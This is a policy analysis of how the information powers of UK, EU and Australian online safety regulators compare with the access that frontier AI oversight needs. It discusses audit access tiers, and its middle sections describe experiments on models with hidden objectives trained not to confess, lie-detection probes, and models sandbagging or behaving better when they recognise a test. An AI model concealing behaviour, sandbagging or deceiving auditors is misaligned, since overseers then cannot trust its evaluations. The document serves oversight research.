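# Online safety regulators' information powers and the access that frontier AI oversight needs

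## The regulators, the models and how to compare a legal power

Online safety regulators are public bodies that enforce laws about illegal and harmful material on social networks, search engines and other internet services. The companies hold most of the facts these regulators need, such as how a feed ranks posts, what a company's own researchers found and how often moderators missed something. Legislatures have therefore given the regulators information powers, which are legal powers to make a company hand over, produce or show information. Officials who want to oversee the most capable AI models lack the same sort of facts, because often only the developer knows how it built a model and what the model did in tests. Whether powers drafted with social networks in mind would also serve those officials depends on legal detail, starting with which companies and harms each legislature had in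 mind.

### Three online safety regimes

The UK Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act 2023* in October of that year and made Ofcom, until then mainly a regulator of broadcasting, telecoms and post, responsible for enforcing it. The Act covers user-to-user services, where people can encounter what others have posted, as well as search engines and sites that publish pornography. It applies to a foreign service that has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or presents a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. It addresses illegal content and activity, such as terrorism material and child sexual abuse, and content that is harmful to children, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Ofcom says in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* that it regulates over 100,000 companies. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that it had added 450 people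 for online safety, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, the European Commission supervises the very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In each member state, a national authority called the Digital Services Coordinator leads supervision of the smaller services based there. All of these services have duties about illegal content, and the very large ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in June 2026 that the Commission had fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million.

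A single official, the eSafety Commissioner, administers Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. The Act covers social media and messaging services, app stores, hosting companies and internet providers. Much of it concerns material that harms a particular person (cyberbullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, intimate images shared without consent), which the Commissioner can order a service to remove. Other parts cover classes of material, such as child abuse and terrorism content, and the general safety standards the government expects of services.

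All three regimes, then, start from a service that people are using and from what may happen to them on it.

### What a frontier model is, and when there is something to see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

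The EU's powers over such models come from a separate law, the AI Act of 2024. The act classes the most capable ones as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers, due to start on 2 August 2026, to demand documents, to evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and to require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

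Developers first train a model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. They then train it further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that a computer can score. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. Internal use often starts before training has finished, with staff using early versions for the company's own coding and research. Developers also test the model during this period, including through dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether it can do seriously harmful things, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. In the last stage, release, the developer either keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a connection for other companies' software, or publishes the weights for anyone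 to download.

A post on a social network harms people when they see it, so a regulator can largely study that harm by examining the live service. Some of the danger from a frontier model comes before release. A thief could copy the weights before the public has heard of the model. If staff have connected the model to the company's computers and the internet, it could do damage there before it has any customers. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have downloaded them, so an overseer who first examines the model on release day has very little left to decide. Early access also has drawbacks. An unfinished version may behave quite differently from the released one, and every outside connection to an unreleased model is one more thing to secure.

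Online safety law does apply before launch in one respect. Under sections 9 and 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider must carry out a fresh risk assessment before it makes any significant change to a service's design or operation. In May 2026 Meta launched Instants, an Instagram feature in which posts disappear after viewing. About five months later, in October, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether Meta had failed to carry out the required assessment properly before the launch. Providers generally do not have to tell Ofcom what they found unless it asks. In spring 2026 Meta, Snap and YouTube promised to tell Ofcom each time a significant change led them to update a risk assessment, and Ofcom welcomed this as more than the Act required.

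### Four kinds of material and six questions

An overseer who wants to look inside an AI company before release will mostly be after four kinds of material:

- Evaluation results, for instance the scores and transcripts from a test in which the model tries to break into a mock company network.
- The model and its internals. An overseer might want to put its own questions to a version that lacks the usual refusals, and access can run from that sort of querying up to study of the weights themselves.
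- Training details, such as how much computing power the developer used, or whether the answers to a safety test had leaked into the training data.
- Incident records, for instance the log of every command that an AI agent issued before it got into a computer it had no permission to use.

Evaluation results, training details and incident records are for the most part documents and data, which a company can copy and send. The model is a working system, and a written description of it is a poor substitute for trying it. A legal power can therefore be strong for one kind of material and nearly useless for another. Six questions bring out the difference:

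1. Who can the regulator compel? A power over providers of online services may miss a laboratory whose newest model serves nobody yet, and even public chatbots fit some of the existing definitions awkwardly.
2. For what purpose? A regulator whose functions concern illegal posts and children's safety cannot simply turn its powers on the theft of model weights.
3. Must the company hand over only information that exists, or can the regulator make it produce more? If the developer never ran a test, there is no result to request.
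4. Can the regulator handle the system itself? Reading a company's account, watching its staff operate the system and running one's own tests give increasingly strong evidence.
5. Who sees the result? It may stay with the regulator, go to other public bodies, or reach outside researchers and the public.
6. What happens on refusal? A fine that a company can treat as a running cost works differently from a criminal charge against a manager.

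### The questions at work: how a feed treats children

A 2026 content case illustrates the answers for a power in ordinary use. Ofcom (2026) announced on 12 March that it was sending large platforms legally binding requests for information about children and recommender systems, the software that picks which posts a person sees next. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had all replied by late May. Ofcom made the requests through information notices under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*.

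Ofcom could clearly compel all three companies, since they run user-to-user services. Section 100 also covers former providers, certain companies that support or give access to a service, and any other person who appears to Ofcom to have the information or to be able to generate or obtain it. A contractor that built an age-estimation tool for one of the platforms could receive a notice too.

Ofcom can use the power for a broad but limited range of purposes. It may demand any information it requires to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them. The Act gives a long list of examples, including checking compliance, writing codes of practice and doing research. Ofcom does not have to suspect a breach first, but it must explain in the notice why it wants the information, and the demand must be proportionate to how it will use the information. Finding out whether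 a feed recommends self-harm posts to thirteen-year-olds is well within these limits.

Ofcom can require a company to "obtain or generate information", so its powers extend to information the company doesn't already have. For example, if a platform had never counted how many accounts belonging to under-16s received eating-disorder content last month, Ofcom could make it do so. Ofcom can also require a test or demonstration, and its *Statement* (2025) on its guidance for these powers mentions the use of datasets in such tests. A test of this kind already goes some way towards what AI developers call an evaluation.

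The difficulty in the feed case was handling the system. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children, but in Ofcom's survey 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had met harmful content within four weeks. When asked about one such occasion, 35 percent recalled they had been scrolling their feed. Children's recollections are decent evidence that the problem exists, but they cannot show what the ranking software did or why. The companies' written answers might show this, if they can be trusted. In May, Ofcom (2026) said that it wanted to "independently verify what services are telling us" and that it was exploring two further powers to do so, an outside expert's report and live remote viewing.

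Remote viewing means that the company must let an authorised person watch its systems, or a test of them, in real time, after at least seven days' notice. According to Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers*, the regulator expects that ordinary screen-sharing on a video call will generally be enough. The company's staff would therefore operate the recommender system while Ofcom watched. That may well be enough to show how a feed treats a child's account, provided that Ofcom chooses what the staff type in. However, Bristows' *Nowhere to hide?*, an overview last updated on 22 October 2026, notes that some of Ofcom's more intrusive powers are still untested.

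Very few people outside Ofcom see how companies reply to its binding notices. Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) summarised how the companies had answered an open letter about child safety, but not their replies to the notices, which the regulator was still studying. The Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had refused to show her the platforms' risk assessments, and that without them she could not judge whether the Act had improved anything (LBC, *Ofcom ‘refused commissioner’s requests to see tech companies’ risk assessments’*). Ofcom replied that the law restricts what it may disclose about businesses. It has also argued, in its account of its approach to supervision, that confidentiality encourages companies to be candid. The Commissioner and Ofcom both seem partly right. Confidentiality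 may get Ofcom franker answers, but it also prevents anyone else from checking how Ofcom assessed them.

Under section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider commits an offence if it fails to comply with an information notice, knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information, encrypts information so that Ofcom cannot read it, or destroys requested information to keep it from Ofcom. A court that convicts a provider can order it to comply. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance, and that person may face criminal liability. Fines for breaches of the Act can reach £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The section 109 offences apply only to a notice that Ofcom gives to the provider of the service concerned, so the contractor with the age-estimation tool must answer its notice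 but does not commit a section 109 offence if it fails to do so.

On 16 July, four months after announcing the notices, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok, partly over whether its age checks work. It had reached no conclusion on any breach, and *UK regulator investigates TikTok over child safety concerns* (Dayanc, 2026) reported that gathering and analysing the evidence would probably take at least three more months. Seven months may be tolerable for a social media feed that will still be running afterwards, but an AI developer can finish training a model, use it internally and release it in less time.

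## What overseers of frontier models need to see

An outsider can learn about a frontier model by questioning it, looking inside it, or studying the company's records of how the model was built and tested. Developers have mostly limited outsiders to asking questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is too little for a serious audit, and much of the later debate starts from that paper.

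### What each kind of access shows and hides

With black-box access, an examiner sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. A single transcript can prove that the model is able to do something, such as write a working exploit, but failing to find one is poor evidence that it can't, because examiners can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Such tests can easily miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) still treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system under examination.

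Black-box access can include much more than the public chatbot. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that outside evaluators might get. Its black-box tier includes versions saved at different points in training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to turn safety classifiers (separate programs that block harmful requests and replies) on or off. If the public version declines to write malware, an examiner can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling, but testing the helpful-only version would largely settle this.

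Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in every thousand tries. An examiner who asks a hundred times has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities could find it on the first try. In this tier, Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the examiner's own examples. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of new examples brought the abilities back. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better idea of what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do.

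White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while it handles a particular input) and the gradients, which show how a small change to any of these numbers would change the output. With gradients, an examiner can search systematically for inputs that break the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect answers that look unbiased. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect. Even a thorough understanding of one set of weights would not show an examiner which other models the company is running.

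Outside-the-box access means access to the code, training data, documents, internal test results and staff around the model. It helps an examiner decide what to test and trace a fault to its cause. Its weakness is that the company wrote most of the material. According to Charnock and colleagues, one kind of access doesn't replace another, since an examiner with the whole training dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

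*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box or white-box access as typical for regulators. For frontier models, this is closer to an aspiration. Charnock and colleagues found no public record, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for those methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

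Researchers also define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues place it one tier lower. A law that only demanded "grey-box access" would leave developers room to dispute what the term covers, so it would be safer to list exactly what an examiner may do.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Level 1 combines black-box access with fairly basic information about the model. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own test methods. Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals, complete test reports and a breakdown of the training data. They match these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the AI Act. The code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access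 but doesn't define the term, so the matching is the researchers' own interpretation. They think developers could already offer Level 2.

Deeper access exposes more information that could be stolen. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone, and a leaked set of fine-tuning examples could help someone misuse the model. Much of this risk is manageable. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which examiners run their analyses through a restricted connection that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They add that nobody has yet built a connection that is flexible, comprehensive and secure.

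### How much deeper access is worth

Casper and colleagues made their case mainly by surveying techniques. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of access with that of two other resources an auditor can run short of, queries and computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job using only the information available to the auditor. They varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries it had to work with, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

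In one task the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A marks the person's group, and E stands for the average. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers, each taking five numbers as input. The probe was given 4 to 100 queries and had 500 to 200,000 parameters. When the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can obtain.

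Another task was to catch a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns either the model's real response or its response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers, gave the probe 1 to 1,400 queries per model, and scored it by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though it includes results from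 the very smallest query budgets. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little.

The remaining task used the real language models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The probe had to classify whether a reply was a lie. The lies came from an existing dataset in which the model was sometimes instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and the probe's size from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

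Most of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, even with all 3,000 transcripts. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma from the reply text alone, so full access had far more room to improve the score on Mistral.

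Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another, so if a company won't give access to its model's internals, more data or computing power might partly make up for it. Their results support a limited version of this. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the lie detector reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. On Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. But in the cheating-developer task, no number of queries helped a probe with access only to the predictions.

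The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where a model under pressure to avoid harm picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the results on new kinds of lie worse, perhaps because the probe was learning the quirks of one kind. An overseer looking for deception in a new model would face the same problem, because it would have no labelled examples of the kinds of lie that haven't been caught yet.

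The experiments provide limited evidence about frontier models. The small classifiers have fewer than a thousand parameters each. The probes are simple, and a better method might extract more from the same access. None of the tasks tested for a dangerous capability. Most importantly, "access" here meant reading the model's layers. Nobody fine-tuned the audited models or altered their activations, although much of the 2024 case for white-box access rests on those techniques. The diminishing returns therefore apply only to reading more layers, and the value of changing the model remains an open question.

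Experiments in which researchers plant a secret in a model come closer to the problem an overseer faces. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and others. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model through an API, the connection that outside software uses, did not. This is evidence for deeper access, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which made the difference.

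In a larger test that Marks also worked on, the most effective tool was a black-box one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent running on the fairly small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. It did best, at 58.0 percent, with a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised success on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but did little or nothing on most of the harder ones. One white-box tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty,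 cut overall success to 22.3 percent.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turned up good evidence often failed to help the investigator agent, because it underused them or couldn't separate signal from noise. A skilled human team might have done better with the same tools. But a regulator that obtained the weights and had no staff who knew how to use them would probably learn less than one with good black-box access and capable staff.

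Fine-tuning may be a better use of deep access. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a method that retrains a limited part of a model worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of replies to trigger prompts, so these were fairly clear cases.

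### Why a score alone is weak evidence

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks and concludes that the model is safe to release. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20 percent because of chance alone. An examiner would also want to know how the company chose the tasks, and whether it ran the test several times and reported the most favorable result.

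Overseers also need to know how hard the company tried to get the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can do far better with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry than it does when answering once. If the company gave its model a single attempt, 3 out of 40 may understate what a more persistent attacker could get from it.

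The result is also specific to the version of the model and the settings tested. A developer may test an early version and release a later one. It may also test with the safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around them. An overseer needs results from tests with the safeguards off, which show what a thief could do with stolen weights, and from tests with them on, which are closer to what an ordinary customer could do.

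Finally, a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately hold back an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overseers can't detect the problem from a score, but they sometimes can from transcripts that include the model's written reasoning, if the model remarks that the situation looks artificial. Access to the activations may help too. Companies can also tune a product to a known test, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent.

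Companies vary widely in what they hand over. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. This was better than no information, but METR had to take it on trust. Charnock and colleagues put full test reports and transcripts at the most informative end of the range, because an examiner can use them to see whether a model failed for lack of ability or because the test was poor. Such transcripts may contain dangerous material, such as details of a pathogen, so a company may reasonably redact parts or limit who reads them.

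### Which training details bear on risk

To assess dangerous capabilities, an overseer needs facts about a model's dual-use training data, not a full account of how the model was made. Dual-use data is material on subjects such as virology or computer security that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Charnock and colleagues start with which topics the developer excluded or included, then add what share of the data is dual-use and how much of it got past the filters. The last figure may be the most informative, because a company can truthfully report that it filtered out a dangerous subject even though its filter missed a good part of it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had told evaluators more than the basic list of topics.

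Overseers need records of later training for a different reason. In the AuditBench experiments, how a model learned a behaviour strongly affected whether anyone could find it. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the improvement over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. So if a developer has trained its model on the sort of question an examiner plans to ask, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing is there, and the examiner can only know about that training from the records.

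Examiners with access to the data can also search for poisoning, where an outsider plants text on the internet in the hope that a developer will train on it. Code and training settings reveal less about risk, but they save an examiner a lot of time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an examiner without those settings has to repeat that work.

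Overseers need computing records because a company may have models it hasn't disclosed. If the records account for all its chips, the company is unlikely to have hidden a training run. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider this accounting technically hard, and expect auditors to rely on a company's own statements about its chips in less demanding audits.

### How confidence grows with time and access

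Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They apply the levels to whole companies because an audit of one product can miss the main danger. For example, a careful audit of a public chatbot is of little use if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without its safeguards.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
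|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on and off; company statements about training | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
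| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A Level 1 auditor can say that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A Level 2 auditor can say that they repeated some of the company's own tests and got the same results, and that the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million a year, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. They want Level 1 to be the minimum for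 all frontier AI and the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. In January 2026 they considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Evaluators have had little time even for Level 1. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues expect such short evaluations to find only obvious problems. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluators never saw.

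### What documents can supply and what takes hands-on work

Gomez, Buick and colleagues found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that checks on how a company is run stay valid for longest and need the least specialised staff, while checks on the model itself go out of date fastest and need experts who are hard to find. The information an overseer needs divides in much the same way.

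A company can meet these by handing over documents and data:

- Full reports of its dangerous-capability evaluations, including the unfavourable runs. They should give the method, the number of attempts, the elicitation effort, the model version, the safeguard settings and any sign that the model recognised the test, with transcripts.
- The dual-use content of the training data, how well the filters worked, what the safety training covered, and whether the developer trained against the kinds of test that examiners use.
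- Computing records for large training runs, and a list of the models in internal use with the tools and permissions each one has.
- Incident records: the original logs and transcripts as well as the company's summary of them.

These need someone to work with the model, the company's systems or its staff:

- Querying the model before release, in a helpful-only version and with the safeguards both on and off, with a high enough limit on queries to get reliable numbers.
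- Fine-tuning the model or studying its internals, where the worry is a concealed behaviour or what a thief could extract. The weights can stay with the developer.
- Repeating a sample of the company's own tests, and checking that the tested model is the one in use.
- Questioning the model involved in an incident, which the outside investigators of the 2026 Hugging Face breach could not do.
- Interviewing staff about how decisions are made in practice.
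- At least 20 business days for most evaluations, and longer for white-box work.
- Enough computing power, working tools and specialists who can use them.

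## Transparency notices and public reporting

A transparency notice is a regulator's order that a company report on set matters, usually for publication. It differs from a confidential demand, such as Ofcom's section 100 notices about children's feeds, mainly in who reads the answer. A regulator can ask for trade secrets and the exact weaknesses in a company's defences if the answer will stay confidential, but if it plans to publish, it has to ask for less or withhold part of the answer. The benefit of publishing is that outside readers may notice what the regulator's own staff missed.

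### The UK's yearly notices

Under section 77 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must send a notice once a year to every provider of a "relevant service", meaning a service in one of three categories. Category 1 contains the biggest social platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, WhatsApp and Roblox. Ofcom puts the threshold for this category at 34 million UK users for a service with a recommender system, or 7 million if users can also forward content to each other. Category 2A covers large search services, and Category 2B covers a further group of user-to-user services.

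The notice specifies what the report must contain, its format, its deadline, and how and when the provider must publish it. The provider must ensure that the information is complete, and accurate in all material respects.

Ofcom can ask only about the matters listed in Schedule 8 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which has 20 for user-to-user services and 16 for search engines. They include how much illegal content appears on a service, how many users have probably encountered it, how the recommendation algorithms treat it, and how the provider assesses risk while it is still designing the service. The last item on each list is any other measure that relates to "online safety matters". Carnegie UK, a foundation that commented on the bill, welcomed this change from a closed list. But the item covers only measures, meaning things a provider does. Testing an AI model might count, though the test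 results fit the wording much less well.

Ministers can add matters to Schedule 8 by regulation after consulting Ofcom, but section 77 limits each notice to information that relates to the user-to-user part of a service or to its search engine. Google and Meta both build frontier models and own Category 1 services. If a minister added "results of dangerous-capability evaluations" to Schedule 8, Ofcom could perhaps ask about a model that runs inside YouTube, but it could not use a notice about YouTube to ask about Google's unreleased models.

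Nobody has yet published a report under this power. Ofcom planned to issue the first notices in 2025, provided the government had passed the necessary secondary legislation (*Nowhere to hide for tech firms on online safety*, 2024). It published the register of categorised services only on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, 2026). In late 2026, it was about to discuss draft notices with providers and expected to send the final ones in 2027 (Ofcom, *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety*), so the first UK reports will arrive more than three years after Parliament passed the Act. Deloitte's *Online Safety Act transparency* describes the draft stage as a company's only chance to contest Ofcom's requests before the notice binds it.

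### Fixed reports in the EU, chosen questions in Australia

The DSA itself requires reports, so regulators don't need to issue notices to get them. Apart from the smallest firms, online intermediaries must publish figures on content moderation every year, such as the number of orders from authorities, complaints from users, removals, and the error rates of automated tools. The very large platforms report every six months. They must also publish their assessments of systemic risk and the results of their independent audits, though they may remove confidential material from the public version as long as the Commission gets the full one. Several rounds of reports have appeared since 2023, and providers must now use a common template. The template makes it easier to compare companies, but nobody can use it to request different information when a new danger appears.

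Australia's eSafety Commissioner chooses the questions that a provider must answer. She can order a single report under section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021, or a series of reports under section 49(2). The questions must concern how far the provider meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are standards issued by the government. A court can penalise a provider for failing to report on an expectation but not for falling short of it, so eSafety relies on the reporting power for much of its enforcement. The provider sends its answers to eSafety, which decides what to publish and normally issues a summary.

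eSafety has used the power far more than Ofcom has used section 77. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, its first published report, in December 2022, covered Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and Omegle. In July 2024 it ordered eight providers to report every six months for two years on child sexual abuse and sexual extortion. Readers can compare the answers company by company in an online tool, which includes some questions about generative AI features. In July 2026 Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*, reported that the Commissioner had found significant gaps in how Apple, Meta, Google and others detect this material.

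In October 2025 eSafety also sent notices to the four companies that provide Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. These services offer AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. eSafety asked how the companies protected children from sexually explicit conversations and encouragement to self-harm. The notices needed no new law because the government had already extended the expectations to generative AI in 2024. They are a useful precedent for questioning an AI company about how its product behaves. Questions about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon would be much harder to connect to expectations about the safety of an online service.

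### Thirty-one questions for Twitter

On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent section 56 notices to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Discord and Twitch about child sexual exploitation. Twitter's notice contained 31 questions about the period from 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023, and Twitter had 35 days to reply. Justice Michael Wheelahan (2026) writes in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* that the questions typically asked first for a yes, a no or a number, and then for an explanation. This is a sensible design, since it is much harder for a company to be vague when it has to give a number than when it can describe its commitment to safety in general terms.

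Twitter merged into X Corp two weeks before the deadline. X replied on time, but it later admitted that its answers to 14 of the 31 questions had gaps. It had not answered parts of three questions and had answered parts of eleven others incompletely, although it was capable of answering them. The gaps concerned topics including recommender systems, how quickly staff responded to users' reports of abuse material, and the detection of livestreamed abuse, according to Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures*.

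eSafety wrote to X about the gaps on 6 April, and X supplied further answers on 5 May. Google had also fallen short. eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short* states that it had replied to specific questions with generic answers, and had given combined information when eSafety asked about individual services. Google received a formal warning. eSafety judged X's failures more serious and in October 2023 issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, which X did not pay.

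X then argued that it had never had to answer, because eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed. Wheelahan rejected this in October 2024, and the full Federal Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025. X eventually admitted the contravention and agreed with eSafety on a penalty of A$650,000, out of a maximum of A$687,500. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered X to pay that penalty, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs.

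Wheelahan wrote that a penalty near the maximum would deter a large corporation and would not be "simply a cost of doing business". That is hard to reconcile with X's 2024 revenue, which Information Age cites as A$3.63 billion. The penalty equals about an hour and a half of that revenue. The problem is the low maximum, since the court couldn't have imposed a much larger penalty. The delay would be an even bigger problem for a regulator using such a power on AI. Three years and three months passed between the notice and the penalty, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

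However, just over ten weeks after the original notice, and long before any court had ruled, X had responded to the gaps eSafety identified. eSafety got most of the information through its questions and a follow-up letter, and the litigation was largely about whether X had to provide it.

A complete answer can still be inaccurate. After eSafety published its report, X said its answer on livestreaming had been inaccurate because of an "inadvertent error". In the revised version that eSafety (2024) published, X explained that it had closed its separate livestreaming app, Periscope, but that every user could still livestream from the main app.

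### Public reporting duties written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main public reporting law for frontier models in the United States. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it will respond if so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

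When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Incident reports go to the state under separate rules.

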